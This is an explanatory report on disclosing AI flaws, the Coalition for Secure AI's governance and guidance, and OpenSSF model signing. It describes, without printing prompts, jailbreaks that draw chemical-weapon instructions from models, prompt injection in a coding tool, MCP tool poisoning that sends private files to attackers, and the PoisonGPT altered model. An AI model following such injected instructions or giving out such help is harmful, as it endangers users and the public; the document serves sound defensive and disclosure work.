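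Before publication, the flaw receives a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone knows they mean the same flaw. The maintainers then release a corrected library, and the parties publish their accounts. The forty companies update their products, and customers install the updates. CERT/CC's *Why this guide* reduces the process to two questions that people keep asking until nothing remains to be done: "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?"

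Researchers who look for flaws take a legal risk, since a company may treat an uninvited test as a break-in. Many vendors therefore offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who follow stated rules. Some also pay for reports through a bug bounty. Recent guidance from CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Japan and the Netherlands recommends that suppliers let researchers report flaws without fear of undue legal action, as CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports.

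The procedure also works for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, which AI companies and maintainers fix together in a project called Akrites. It works less well for flaws in the AI systems themselves.

### Flaws without a patch

The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) discusses what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. In 2023 the institute began setting up a team to respond to AI security incidents. The team's leaders presented their early lessons at a security conference in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

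CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of problems with internet-connected devices, drawn from a study in 2014 and 2015, and its staff later extended it to AI. They write that most vendors and researchers in ordinary software have settled how long to wait before publishing. When they talked with people who work on AI, they found it unclear what the expectations were, or even what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

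When a flaw in an image library is repaired, every computer that installs the new version will reject the malformed picture that triggered it. Training a language model to refuse a jailbreak doesn't guarantee that it will always refuse it, so it is hard to say when the repair is complete and the embargo on publishing the flaw can end. A company that built its product on another company's model may be unable to change the model at all.

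CERT/CC's staff also encounter vendors who have nobody to receive a report. Some of these companies have strong safety engineers but little experience with internet security. They are surprised that strangers write to them about flaws, and CERT/CC compares their reactions to the stages of grief, from denial to acceptance. These are experienced coordinators' observations, not a count of cases, so they don't show how common each problem is.

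*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes two further difficulties with what counts as a flaw. The first is that some flaws are statistical. A single picture is enough to prove that the image library has a fault, but someone who reports that a recruitment model marks down applicants with foreign names has to show a difference across many applications. The second is that bias of this kind often falls outside the accepted definition of a vulnerability, so a security team could believe the report and still close the case.

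Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed a parallel procedure for "flaws", a broader category that includes biased or untrustworthy behaviour. An independent panel would adjudicate, since a vendor and a finder may disagree about whether the model has done anything wrong. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, one of the paper's authors admitted that the paper had left out the drawbacks of the process, mostly because nobody had tested the process. AI Village tried parts of it at the second DEF CON exercise, in 2024.

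### What companies exclude

The best evidence on company practice is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The researchers identified 264 companies from lists of AI products in nine categories by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on bug bounty platforms, in a standard file that websites use for security contacts, through search engines and on the company's own site. They sorted the policies by content. To check that their categories were clear, two of them independently coded 100 passages, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce).

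Ninety-six of the companies (36%) had no apparent way to report a flaw. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The earliest mention dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty.

The table shows how often those policies put selected kinds of flaw in or out of scope, according to Piao and colleagues' counts.

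| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 1 | 6 |

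Companies consistently accept reports of traditional security flaws, such as one customer being able to read another's data. They also accept reports of model extraction, which threatens their own property. They are much less willing to accept reports that a model produces harmful or false statements.

The numbers in each row are small. Only eleven mentions concern jailbreaking, and most companies don't mention AI at all. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports about it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no mention of AI in its policy but had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. The study is therefore better evidence of what a finder can learn from a policy than of what a company will do with a report.

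Eight companies excluded such flaws because they wanted evidence of a security impact, seven because they regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model, five because they said the flaws could not be reproduced reliably, and four because they considered the risk low. Only two said that the flaw could not be patched, although much of the debate about AI disclosure concerns this problem. Companies more often argue that the flaw isn't a security matter.

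Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the public AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but about 5% of the companies accepted reports on these subjects. The database depends heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a quietly repaired data leak, so the true mismatch may be smaller. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least provide a separate channel for safety reports and track what comes in, even if they don't pay bounties for offensive answers.

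### One prompt, three companies

Suppose an independent researcher writes a prompt that gets past the guardrails of models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and all three give instructions for making a chemical weapon. The researcher records the exact wording, the version of each model and the share of attempts that worked, and stops there.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how someone who found a jailbreak could report it to each company in August 2026. At Anthropic, they would have to be accepted into a bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may not reveal even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent. Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme and points users to the feedback buttons in its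 products, where they can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method. SpaceXAI gives an email address for safety problems. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, enclosing redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

The order of these reports matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether someone who has signed a company's agreement may report the same jailbreak to its competitors. It would be prudent for the finder to contact Google, SpaceXAI and a coordinator before signing anything, or to get written permission to contact them afterwards. CERT/CC could then approach all three companies together and propose one publication date. The finder might also ask CERT/CC to warn businesses that have built products on the three models, since those businesses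 may be able to add their own filters.

The finder should tell the public later than the companies, and in less detail, because posting the prompt would give it to anyone who wants a chemical weapon. After the companies have had time to respond, the finder could describe the technique in general terms and withhold the prompt and the models' answers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend. If SpaceXAI never replies, the finder faces the same dilemma as with an unresponsive software vendor. Setting a deadline for publishing puts pressure on the company but may expose people to harm if the company ignores it.

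Different rules would apply if the finder had used the same prompt to get help with a cyberattack. Anthropic has a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. It requires no non-disclosure agreement, allows publication once the finder has agreed the timing with Anthropic, and permits reports to other vendors. A finder's freedom to speak can therefore depend on which harmful request they tested. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the programme after the US government shut down access to the model over a reported cyber jailbreak. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one case.

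Both writers want reform and have personal experience of the system's failures. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. The companies have arguments too. According to Piao and colleagues, Google says in its policy that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. The first argument is reasonable when someone gets a chatbot to write a rude poem, but not when someone gets help making a chemical weapon, which would harm other people. On feasibility, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

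In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute also supported bounties for finding ways around AI guardrails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

### A form and a place to send it

Plans for a shared reporting system go back to a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports that the participants called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and better ways to share findings. Several participants turned these ideas into a proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025).

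Majumdar and colleagues adopted the proposal in their recommendations for red teaming. In their summary, finders would fill in a standard report and follow agreed rules while testing, and in return companies would extend safe harbour to people who test AI systems in good faith. A coordination centre would route each report by its tags. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, while a government agency could subscribe to every report tagged as affecting cybersecurity. The finder of the three-company prompt would then not need to know who was responsible for what.

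Longpre, Zhu and colleagues later built a working version of the form and the routing, described in *FLARE-AI* (2026). They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Only three of the 12 let the finder stay anonymous. Most forms asked for the model's name but not whether the finder had used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers need that information to reproduce the problem. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already made the flaw public, though the people who receive reports consider this vital for deciding what to handle first.

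Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted detail. The team compromised on a form that changes according to the answers, with six required fields and up to 30 in all.

A user of FLARE-AI first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing evidence of such material can be a crime, so a user who answers yes to the last question cannot submit the report through the system and instead gets advice on which authorities to contact.

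The finder of the chemical-weapon prompt would answer no, yes and no. The form would then show questions about malicious use, and the finder would select the three affected models. FLARE-AI would produce a machine-readable report and suggest recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. The finder could download the report without sending it, and FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. The suggested recipients can include public incident databases, and the finder would be wise to leave these off the list while the prompt still works.

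One possible recipient is VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to correspond with finders and vendors. CERT/CC staff can look for the same weakness in other companies' products, arrange disclosure, and issue CVE numbers where appropriate. According to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, all reports to CISA will have to go through CISA's own new platform after 17 November 2026. People who maintain a single form for many recipients will have to keep up with such changes.

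There is little evidence so far that FLARE-AI works. During the consultation, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the developers corrected. Such sessions can show that people are able to complete a form, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether more people report flaws, whether companies handle the reports faster, or whether repairs follow. They list these questions as future work. They also acknowledge that they consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and that attackers might try to obtain reports on unrepaired flaws.

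Even a perfect reporting form cannot make a company read the reports it receives, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house. It would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company and the relevant governments under a limited embargo, and publish figures on how long repairs take. The companies would pay the bounties. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information, and the Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed a way to share incidents confidentially. Outsiders can learn little from these private exchanges about how quickly any company repairs its guardrails.

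### Khlaaf's objection to scoring harms

Companies that receive many reports have to rank them, and security teams usually do so with a severity score. Well before FLARE-AI appeared, Heidy Khlaaf criticised proposals for bug bounties that would use scoring methods from security to rank the harms AI might cause, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023).

Khlaaf bases her argument on the difference between protecting a system from outsiders, which is the purpose of threat modelling, and protecting the world from the system, which is the purpose of hazard analysis. Safety engineers look for hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and judge the risk of each by how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System and similar schemes rate individual weaknesses, often quite subjectively, and do not examine the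 design of the whole system. Khlaaf argues that these schemes were designed for a different purpose, and that using them to score harms may give people false reassurance.

Suppose a language model gets a drug dose wrong in one answer out of 200. The error poses no danger to a novelist using the model to write a hospital scene. But a hospital whose staff ask it for 1,000 doses a month can expect about five wrong answers. If a pharmacist catches nine errors in ten, a wrong dose will reach a patient about once every two months. A single score for the flaw would hide this difference. Khlaaf therefore wants assessors to define where and how a system will operate before they estimate its risks, as engineers do for self-driving cars. She considers it impossible to assess a general-purpose model's risks across every conceivable use.

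The best reply is that reporting a flaw is separate from scoring it. The hospital can do its calculation only if someone tells it about the one wrong answer in 200, and a disclosure system is a good way to do that. Such a system also doesn't have to treat every harm as a vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues cite Khlaaf's paper for their definition of a hazard, and their opening questions separate flaws that an attacker could use from those that need no attacker. Khlaaf accepts that threat modelling can contribute to a larger safety assessment.

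This answers the objection for reporting, but scoring remains a problem. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks in 2026. That is fairly close to the original use of security scores, because there is an attacker and a developer who has to decide which jailbreak to block first. A similar scale for wrong doses or biased recruitment would be open to Khlaaf's criticism, since the harm depends on who relies on the answer and who checks it.

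Khlaaf's distinction also affects whether a flaw should be kept secret. An embargo is meant to keep a flaw from attackers until a repair is ready. But the hospital's model can give a wrong dose without being attacked, and the pharmacist won't know to look more carefully until the flaw is disclosed. When a flaw needs no attacker to cause harm, there is a strong case for telling the users and the vendor on the same day.

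## The Coalition for Secure AI: how an industry consortium writes guidance

AI developers adopted red teaming and flaw reporting separately, and their practices still differ. An industry consortium tries to get many companies to agree on one written version of these practices. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a useful example because it publishes its rules, prices and guidance, and does much of its drafting in public.

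### Founding and charter

CoSAI began on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, an American conference. Two Google security executives, Adkins and Venables (2024), wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that Google had spent about a year bringing the coalition together. The 13 other founding members included the AI developers Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI, the chipmakers Intel and NVIDIA, and security companies such as Chainguard and Wiz. OASIS Open, a non-profit consortium that publishes standards in fields from cryptography to emergency management, hosts the coalition and supplies its basic rules.

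CoSAI's charter describes AI security as "a fragmented endeavor". Developers had scattered and often inconsistent guidelines, and even experienced organisations found it hard to assess the risks. The founders planned to write shared guidance and release free tools. Google had already published its Secure AI Framework in 2023. Under the charter, that framework remains separate, but Google may contribute parts of it, just as any member may contribute its own work.

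The founders set up three working groups, called workstreams. One deals with the origins of AI models and their components, another with how defenders should prepare for attacks that involve AI, and a third with how companies manage AI security risks. CoSAI added a fourth, on AI agents, in mid-2025, according to Zenity, a security company that supports the coalition.

### Who contributes and who votes

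Anyone can contribute without paying. Under the governance rules of CoSAI (2024), people may join a workstream's mailing list, attend its meetings, or propose changes in its public GitHub repository. Even workstream leaders don't have to come from a sponsoring organisation.

CoSAI's sponsors pay annual dues, which range from $2,600 for a company with fewer than ten employees to $31,500 for one with 2,000 or more. Premier sponsors pay $70,000. In return, each sponsor, whether a nine-person start-up or Google, gets one vote on the Project Governing Board, which oversees the budget and approves official publications, according to CoSAI's website.

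Premier sponsors get more say over the technical work because each premier or founding sponsor may appoint one member of the Technical Steering Committee, which oversees the workstreams. The board also appoints at least two members from outside the sponsors, and normally no more than one per workstream. One of these outsiders represents the committee on the board, so that no company has two votes there. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025) counted more than 45 partner organisations. If each had a vote on the board, the outsider would hold about 2% of the total.

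### From draft to official document

Workstream leads run the meetings and maintain the repository. Special interest groups work on narrower subjects, such as the security of code written with AI. Most decisions are made by lazy consensus, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects in the time allowed. CoSAI does not allow it for the final approval of a document.

The table shows the steps. The first is based on the proposal template in OASIS Open's repository for the workstream on agents, and the others on CoSAI's governance rules.

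| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Anyone may propose; the workstream's leads decide | 3 days for objections |
| Major change to a draft | Contributors comment | At least 7 working days |
| End of drafting | Leads secure the contributors' agreement | No fixed limit |
| Review | Steering committee and board, at the same time | 5 days |
| First approval | Steering committee, by a majority of all its voting members | No fixed limit |
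| Final approval | Board, by consensus or by a vote if a member requests one | 3 to 5 days for consensus |

The last three steps can take a few weeks. CoSAI is much faster than ISO partly because it needs only its own sponsors' consent.

CoSAI wants ISO to be able to adopt its work, which requires some legal preparation. If people from twelve companies write a document together, their employers may own the copyright, so ISO could need permission from all twelve before publishing or revising the text. A contributor could also recommend a technique that their employer has patented, and the employer could later demand fees from everyone who followed the advice.

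CoSAI deals with both problems before the writing starts. Contributors sign a licence agreement covering their work and, for anything substantial, promise not to assert patents over it. Anyone contributing for an employer also needs the employer's signature. CoSAI publishes documents under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt them with credit, and code under the similarly permissive Apache licence. CoSAI says the agreements allow its work to pass through OASIS's standardisation stages and potentially go to a body such as ISO.

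The board decides whether and when to begin that process, according to OASIS Open's handbook for such projects. Sponsors can then vote on the text again, because their membership includes a vote on every candidate OASIS standard.

### A proposal that took a year

CoSAI has worked on the question of who is responsible when an AI system fails. When a company's chatbot leaks private data, the company can blame the cloud service that hosts it, the cloud service can blame the software developer, and the developer can blame the model. Cloud companies faced a similar problem years ago and responded with "shared responsibility models", which divide security tasks between the provider and the customer.

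*Shared Responsibility Model for AI* reached CoSAI as a GitHub proposal to divide responsibility among customers, service providers and the companies that supply models. CoSAI's proposal form has fields for estimated effort and drawbacks. The proposal estimated that the work would take a week or two, and listed as possible drawbacks disputes over ownership, a scope that might keep growing, and disagreement between legal, sales, security and research staff.

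CoSAI also considered two existing alternatives. Microsoft had a shared responsibility model for AI on its Azure cloud service, but it predated AI agents and did not cover industry-specific rules. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had proposed another model in 2023, and CoSAI could have worked with the Alliance on it. Although CoSAI was founded to reduce fragmentation, it wrote a third model. It has since taken part in MOSAIC, an effort to reconcile competing frameworks.

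The work took about a year, according to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026). By draft 0.7 the three groups had become five layers, and a companion website, *CoSAI Wizards*, let readers explore them. The board approved CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) on 26 May 2026, and CoSAI announced it two days later.

The document credits nine contributors and nine reviewers, but three people appear on both lists. The other reviewers included staff from Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Dell and Cisco. Google's reviewer also co-chairs the governing board and Anthropic's co-chairs the steering committee, and both bodies approved the document. Such overlap is common in small projects, but it means the successive approvals are not fully independent checks.

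### What a company has to do

The framework's main rule is that every activity in an AI system should have exactly one accountable party. A company breaks its system into components, then assigns each to an owner. The table applies the five layers to the furniture shop whose AI assistant answers customers' emails.

| Layer | What it covers | Example at the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Company rules and legal duties | The shop decides what the assistant may promise customers |
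| Information | Data and access to it | The shop decides which order records the assistant may use |
| Application | The product built around the model | The developer writes the code that limits access to those records |
| Platform | Hosting and computing | The cloud company keeps the shop's data apart from other customers' data |
| Model provider | The model and its documentation | The model's maker documents its known weaknesses |

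CoSAI works through an example of an attack, much like the fraudster's email to the shop, in which a chatbot exposes personal data. The model's maker is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the trick and for documenting that susceptibility. The cloud company is responsible for limiting how far the damage spreads, and the developer for the missing access controls. The shop is responsible for classifying its data, limiting the assistant's access and planning its incident response.

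Four parties are still responsible for parts of the incident, so the rule of one accountable party works only after someone has separated those parts. Even then, the customer can't tell from the rule whom to ask for compensation. CoSAI leaves liability and penalties to law and contracts, and advises companies to settle them with their suppliers. Assigning responsibilities is most useful before an attack, when the shop may discover that each supplier thought another was writing the access controls.

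CoSAI's plan allows 30 days for assessment, 90 days for putting the framework in place and 12 months for reaching what it calls operational maturity. Companies also have to keep evidence. A model's maker should supply documents about the model's training data, tests for bias and red-teaming results, and a cloud company an independent audit report and a summary of attempts to break in.

CoSAI grades a system's freedom to act from 0 to 5 and asks for more evidence at higher levels. If a member of staff approves every reply before the furniture shop's assistant sends it, the assistant is at level 2, and the shop should test every three months that people can override it. If the assistant acts by itself while staff only monitor it, it is at level 4, and somebody should test the off switch monthly or after each new deployment. An auditor could check these requirements, although CoSAI does not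 send auditors.

CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) is more technical. MCP is an open standard, originally from Anthropic, for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Programs called MCP servers offer the model tools, each with a written description. In an attack known as tool poisoning, someone hides instructions in a tool's description. The model reads them and may follow them, for example by sending private files to the attacker.

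The board approved the paper on 8 January 2026. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) announced it on 27 January as covering "nearly forty" threats. The paper's breakdown contains 34, of which seven are new with MCP, eight are familiar threats that take a different form there, and 19 are conventional computer security threats. Since more than half are conventional, the list suggests that a company with good existing security practices has a head start.

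A company that follows the paper should keep a list of approved MCP servers, check each one's digital signature before installing it, and give it no more access than it needs. Any server that can open files or execute commands should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do. The company should also record each tool call the model makes, with its inputs and the prompt that led to it, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack.

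### Where safety falls outside the scope

CoSAI's charter covers attacks such as model theft, training data corruption and prompt injection. It excludes content safety issues, including false information, hateful or abusive content, bias, and the generation of malware and phishing messages. The standard notice at the end of the responsibility framework goes further and excludes "safety" itself, along with ethics and fairness. The MCP paper has a narrower exclusion, leaving out general questions of safety and alignment only "beyond their security implications".

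CoSAI's guidance has not kept to these limits. The responsibility framework opens its case for clearer accountability partly by citing Air Canada, which had to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The chatbot gave a false answer without being attacked, which is the kind of failure the charter excludes. The framework also expects model makers to test for bias, and gives the companies that supply software for running agents the main responsibility for safety controls on the agents' use of tools.

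The MCP paper also covers accidents. It warns developers against giving a model a powerful tool and trusting it to use the tool well, because attackers can manipulate models and models also make errors of judgement on their own. A sandbox, or a tool that can only look up one order, protects the furniture shop in both cases. CoSAI's guidance contributes to AI safety in cases like these, where the same measure limits both attacks and mistakes.

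CoSAI's guidance helps less when the danger comes from the AI's output itself. CoSAI says that a hospital using an AI diagnostic tool should be able to show regulators who checked the tool's outputs before it went into use. That is sensible advice, but the hospital also needs to know how to check the outputs and how many errors it can accept. Those questions belong to the safety work that CoSAI has excluded from its scope.

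An advantage of the narrow scope is that competing companies can all agree that nobody should steal their models, while they might argue for years about which content is hateful. The scope also helps explain why none of the founding members, the premier sponsors named in 2026 or the contributors to the two papers is an independent AI safety research organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI do safety research, but they also sell AI models.

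The charter's drafters hoped to cooperate with outside groups, including the Frontier Model Forum and Partnership on AI, which both work on safety. In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) welcomed three outside organisations to its steering committee: OWASP, a non-profit known for its guidance on software security; the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development; and the Cloud Security Alliance. They brought more experience of security and open-source software than of AI safety. The proposed products of CoSAI's governance workstream, listed on its website, include "responsible scaling policies", an idea from AI safety in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The six publications in the review cover subjects such as digital signatures for models, incident response and the identity of AI agents, but none is a responsible scaling policy.

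### Vendors writing for their own market

Many of CoSAI's members sell security products, so they may gain when CoSAI advises companies to buy more security. Adversa AI, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, helped lead the work on the MCP paper. Adversa AI's *Model context protocol (MCP) risks* summarises the threats described in that paper and then advertises the company's testing platform as a way to find them. The responsibility framework's list of benefits for vendors begins with "faster sales cycles".

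The MCP paper lists trusted execution environments among the things that organisations "must" use with MCP. These environments are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot easily inspect. The paper names Intel's and AMD's versions, and one of the four people who led the workstream works for Intel.

The US National Security Agency, which does not sell such products, published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* in 2026. It recommends many of the same measures, including sandboxes, strict checks on inputs, signed messages, detailed logs and searches for unauthorised servers, but it does not tell companies to use trusted execution environments. Most of CoSAI's advice therefore looks sound, but a small company should ask whether it needs trusted execution environments before paying for them. The comparison cannot show that CoSAI included them because of Intel's interest.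 Intel's competitors could benefit too, and CoSAI acknowledges in its paper that the hardware does not fix flaws in the programs that run on it.

Vendors can also benefit from how guidance divides the work. In CoSAI's example of the leaking chatbot, the model's maker must document weaknesses, while the application's developer must build the guardrails that should have stopped the leak. This division suits companies that make models, one of which supplied a reviewer. But it is also good engineering, as in the furniture shop's case. It is unclear from the text alone which consideration mattered more.

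CoSAI describes technical participation as free to all developers, and a critic could have objected to the hardware requirement while the paper was still a draft. In practice, companies do most of the work because they can pay people to do it. Apart from its leads and editors, the MCP paper names 21 contributors. Twenty listed a company, including five who listed IBM, and none listed a university, a government agency or a consumer group.

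A critic who joined could argue for a change but would have no vote on final approval. Openness helps outsiders detect bias more than it helps them prevent it. They can see who wrote a document, compare it with advice from people with nothing to sell, and publish a corrected version under the Creative Commons licence.

### Evidence that anyone uses the guidance

CoSAI's announcements give more information about its members than about who uses its guidance. In February 2026, OASIS Open (2026) announced that Meta had become a premier sponsor, alongside companies such as Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Membership shows that a company will pay dues and wants a voice in the work, but not that its own engineers follow the guidance. Companies can also follow the guidance without joining.

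Citations are somewhat better evidence. The NSA mentions the MCP paper in the conclusion of its guidance as a parallel effort that raised closely related concerns, but does not tell anyone to adopt it. The mention shows that specialists outside the coalition knew about the paper and took it seriously four months after its release.

There are also signs of interest from individuals. In June 2026 the security practitioner Chuvala (2026) tried to work out how the five layers apply to Anthropic in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, and said nobody had yet written such a mapping. CoSAI's repository for agent security had 120 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. But people can star a repository without reading it, and one outsider's mapping does not commit Anthropic to anything.

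Stronger evidence would come from a purchasing contract that requires suppliers to follow the framework, or from a bank that shows its examiners a completed list of owners. CoSAI's July 2026 review reports neither, although the responsibility framework was then only two months old. The MCP paper had been out for half a year, and its writers were already preparing a second version. They say they are working with Anthropic and MCP's maintainers, so the clearest sign of influence may become changes to the protocol itself, such as a safer default setting, which would protect even companies that have never heard of CoSAI.

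## Model signing: a shared tool for checking where a model came from

One of CoSAI's papers recommends free software that lets people who download an AI model check who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, developed the software.

### A download of unknown origin

Suppose the developer of the furniture shop's assistant wants to use an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. The developer downloads a folder of files from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Kaggle where people share models. The largest file contains billions of weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether an attacker has changed a few. An attacker could have broken into the hub, taken over the maker's account, or uploaded an altered copy under a similar name.

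Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that public hubs did not show whether an uploaded model matched what its makers had intended during training, and offered no way to trace it back to them.

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the risk with PoisonGPT, an open model it altered to give a false answer about the first moon landing and uploaded under a misspelling of the maker's name. Google (2023) argued that signatures would make such attacks detectable, because an altered model would either fail a check or lead investigators to the attacker. A developer downloading the model would still have to notice the misspelling, since attackers can validly sign models under their own names.

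### From files to a signature

A hash is a short number computed from data, like the checksum on Alice's message to Bob. Cryptographers design hash functions so that changing any part of a file gives a completely different hash, and so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives a number usually written as 64 characters, whatever the size of the file.

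If the maker publishes the model's hashes next to it, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hashes too. A digital signature solves this problem. The maker signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so they don't need a shared secret as Alice and Bob did for their authentication code.

OpenSSF's tool, model-signing, first hashes every file in the model's folder. A model can take up more than 100 gigabytes, so the tool can save time by splitting large files and hashing the pieces separately. It then lists each file's name and hash in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one signature covers the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which divides text into the units the model processes. The tool saves the signature in a separate file, so it works with any model format.

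The signature proves only that someone with a particular private key signed the manifest, so the user also has to know whose key it is. Makers can use keys or certificates they already have, but anyone who steals a long-lived key can sign anything with it. Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, and the signer throws the key away after using it.

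Sigstore also records the signing in a public log, which is designed so that entries can be added but not changed or removed. The entry helps show that the model was signed before the certificate expired, which matters because most people download a model much later. A maker who watches the log can also discover that someone has stolen their login, because signing a model with it creates an entry the maker didn't expect.

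After downloading the model, the developer tells the tool which identity to expect and which company should have confirmed it. The tool checks the signature, the identity and the log entry. It then hashes the files again, and verification fails if the results differ from the manifest.

### One changed byte

Suppose a toy model consists of two files. The file weights.bin contains only the letters "abc", and greeting.txt contains only the word "hello". The maker signs a manifest that lists both files' hashes. An attacker then capitalizes the "h" in "hello", which changes a single byte. The table gives the first eight characters of each SHA-256 hash.

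| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.bin | ba7816bf | ba7816bf | Yes |
| greeting.txt | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 | No |

Verification fails, and the developer should not load the model. If the attacker also writes the new hash into the manifest, the maker's signature no longer matches it. If the attacker then signs the new manifest, the signature carries the attacker's identity and fails the developer's check for the maker's identity. To get the change past the developer, the attacker has to sign as the maker, for example by stealing the maker's login.

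A check can fail without an attack, for example because an incomplete download changed a hash or a colleague saved an extra file in the folder. The instructions in IBM's *Signature verification* therefore begin with confirming that the large files have arrived and that nobody has added, removed or changed anything.

The check covers only the files listed in the manifest. If a maker signs only the weights, the other files in the release remain open to tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that makers on open hubs rarely sign the whole release.

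### Code from OpenSSF, guidance from CoSAI

In October 2023, Google proposed that developers sign their models with Sigstore and that model hubs mark the signed ones with a badge. OpenSSF's working group on AI and machine learning developed a model-signing tool with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, an AI security company, and released version 1.0 on 4 April 2025. That June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) published the signature format as a specification in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, so that other tools could produce and read the same signatures. The four worked for Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, and they thanked contributors at Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

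On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), members of both organisations explained how they would divide the work. Mihai Maruseac of Google, who helps lead the OpenSSF group, said it was working on code to hash and sign models and on a way to record their history. Dave LaBianca, also of Google and a member of CoSAI's governing board, said that executives want a claim they can make to the outside world. CoSAI would help work out what such claims should contain, such as whether a model's maker should have to state the geographical area in which the training data was allowed.

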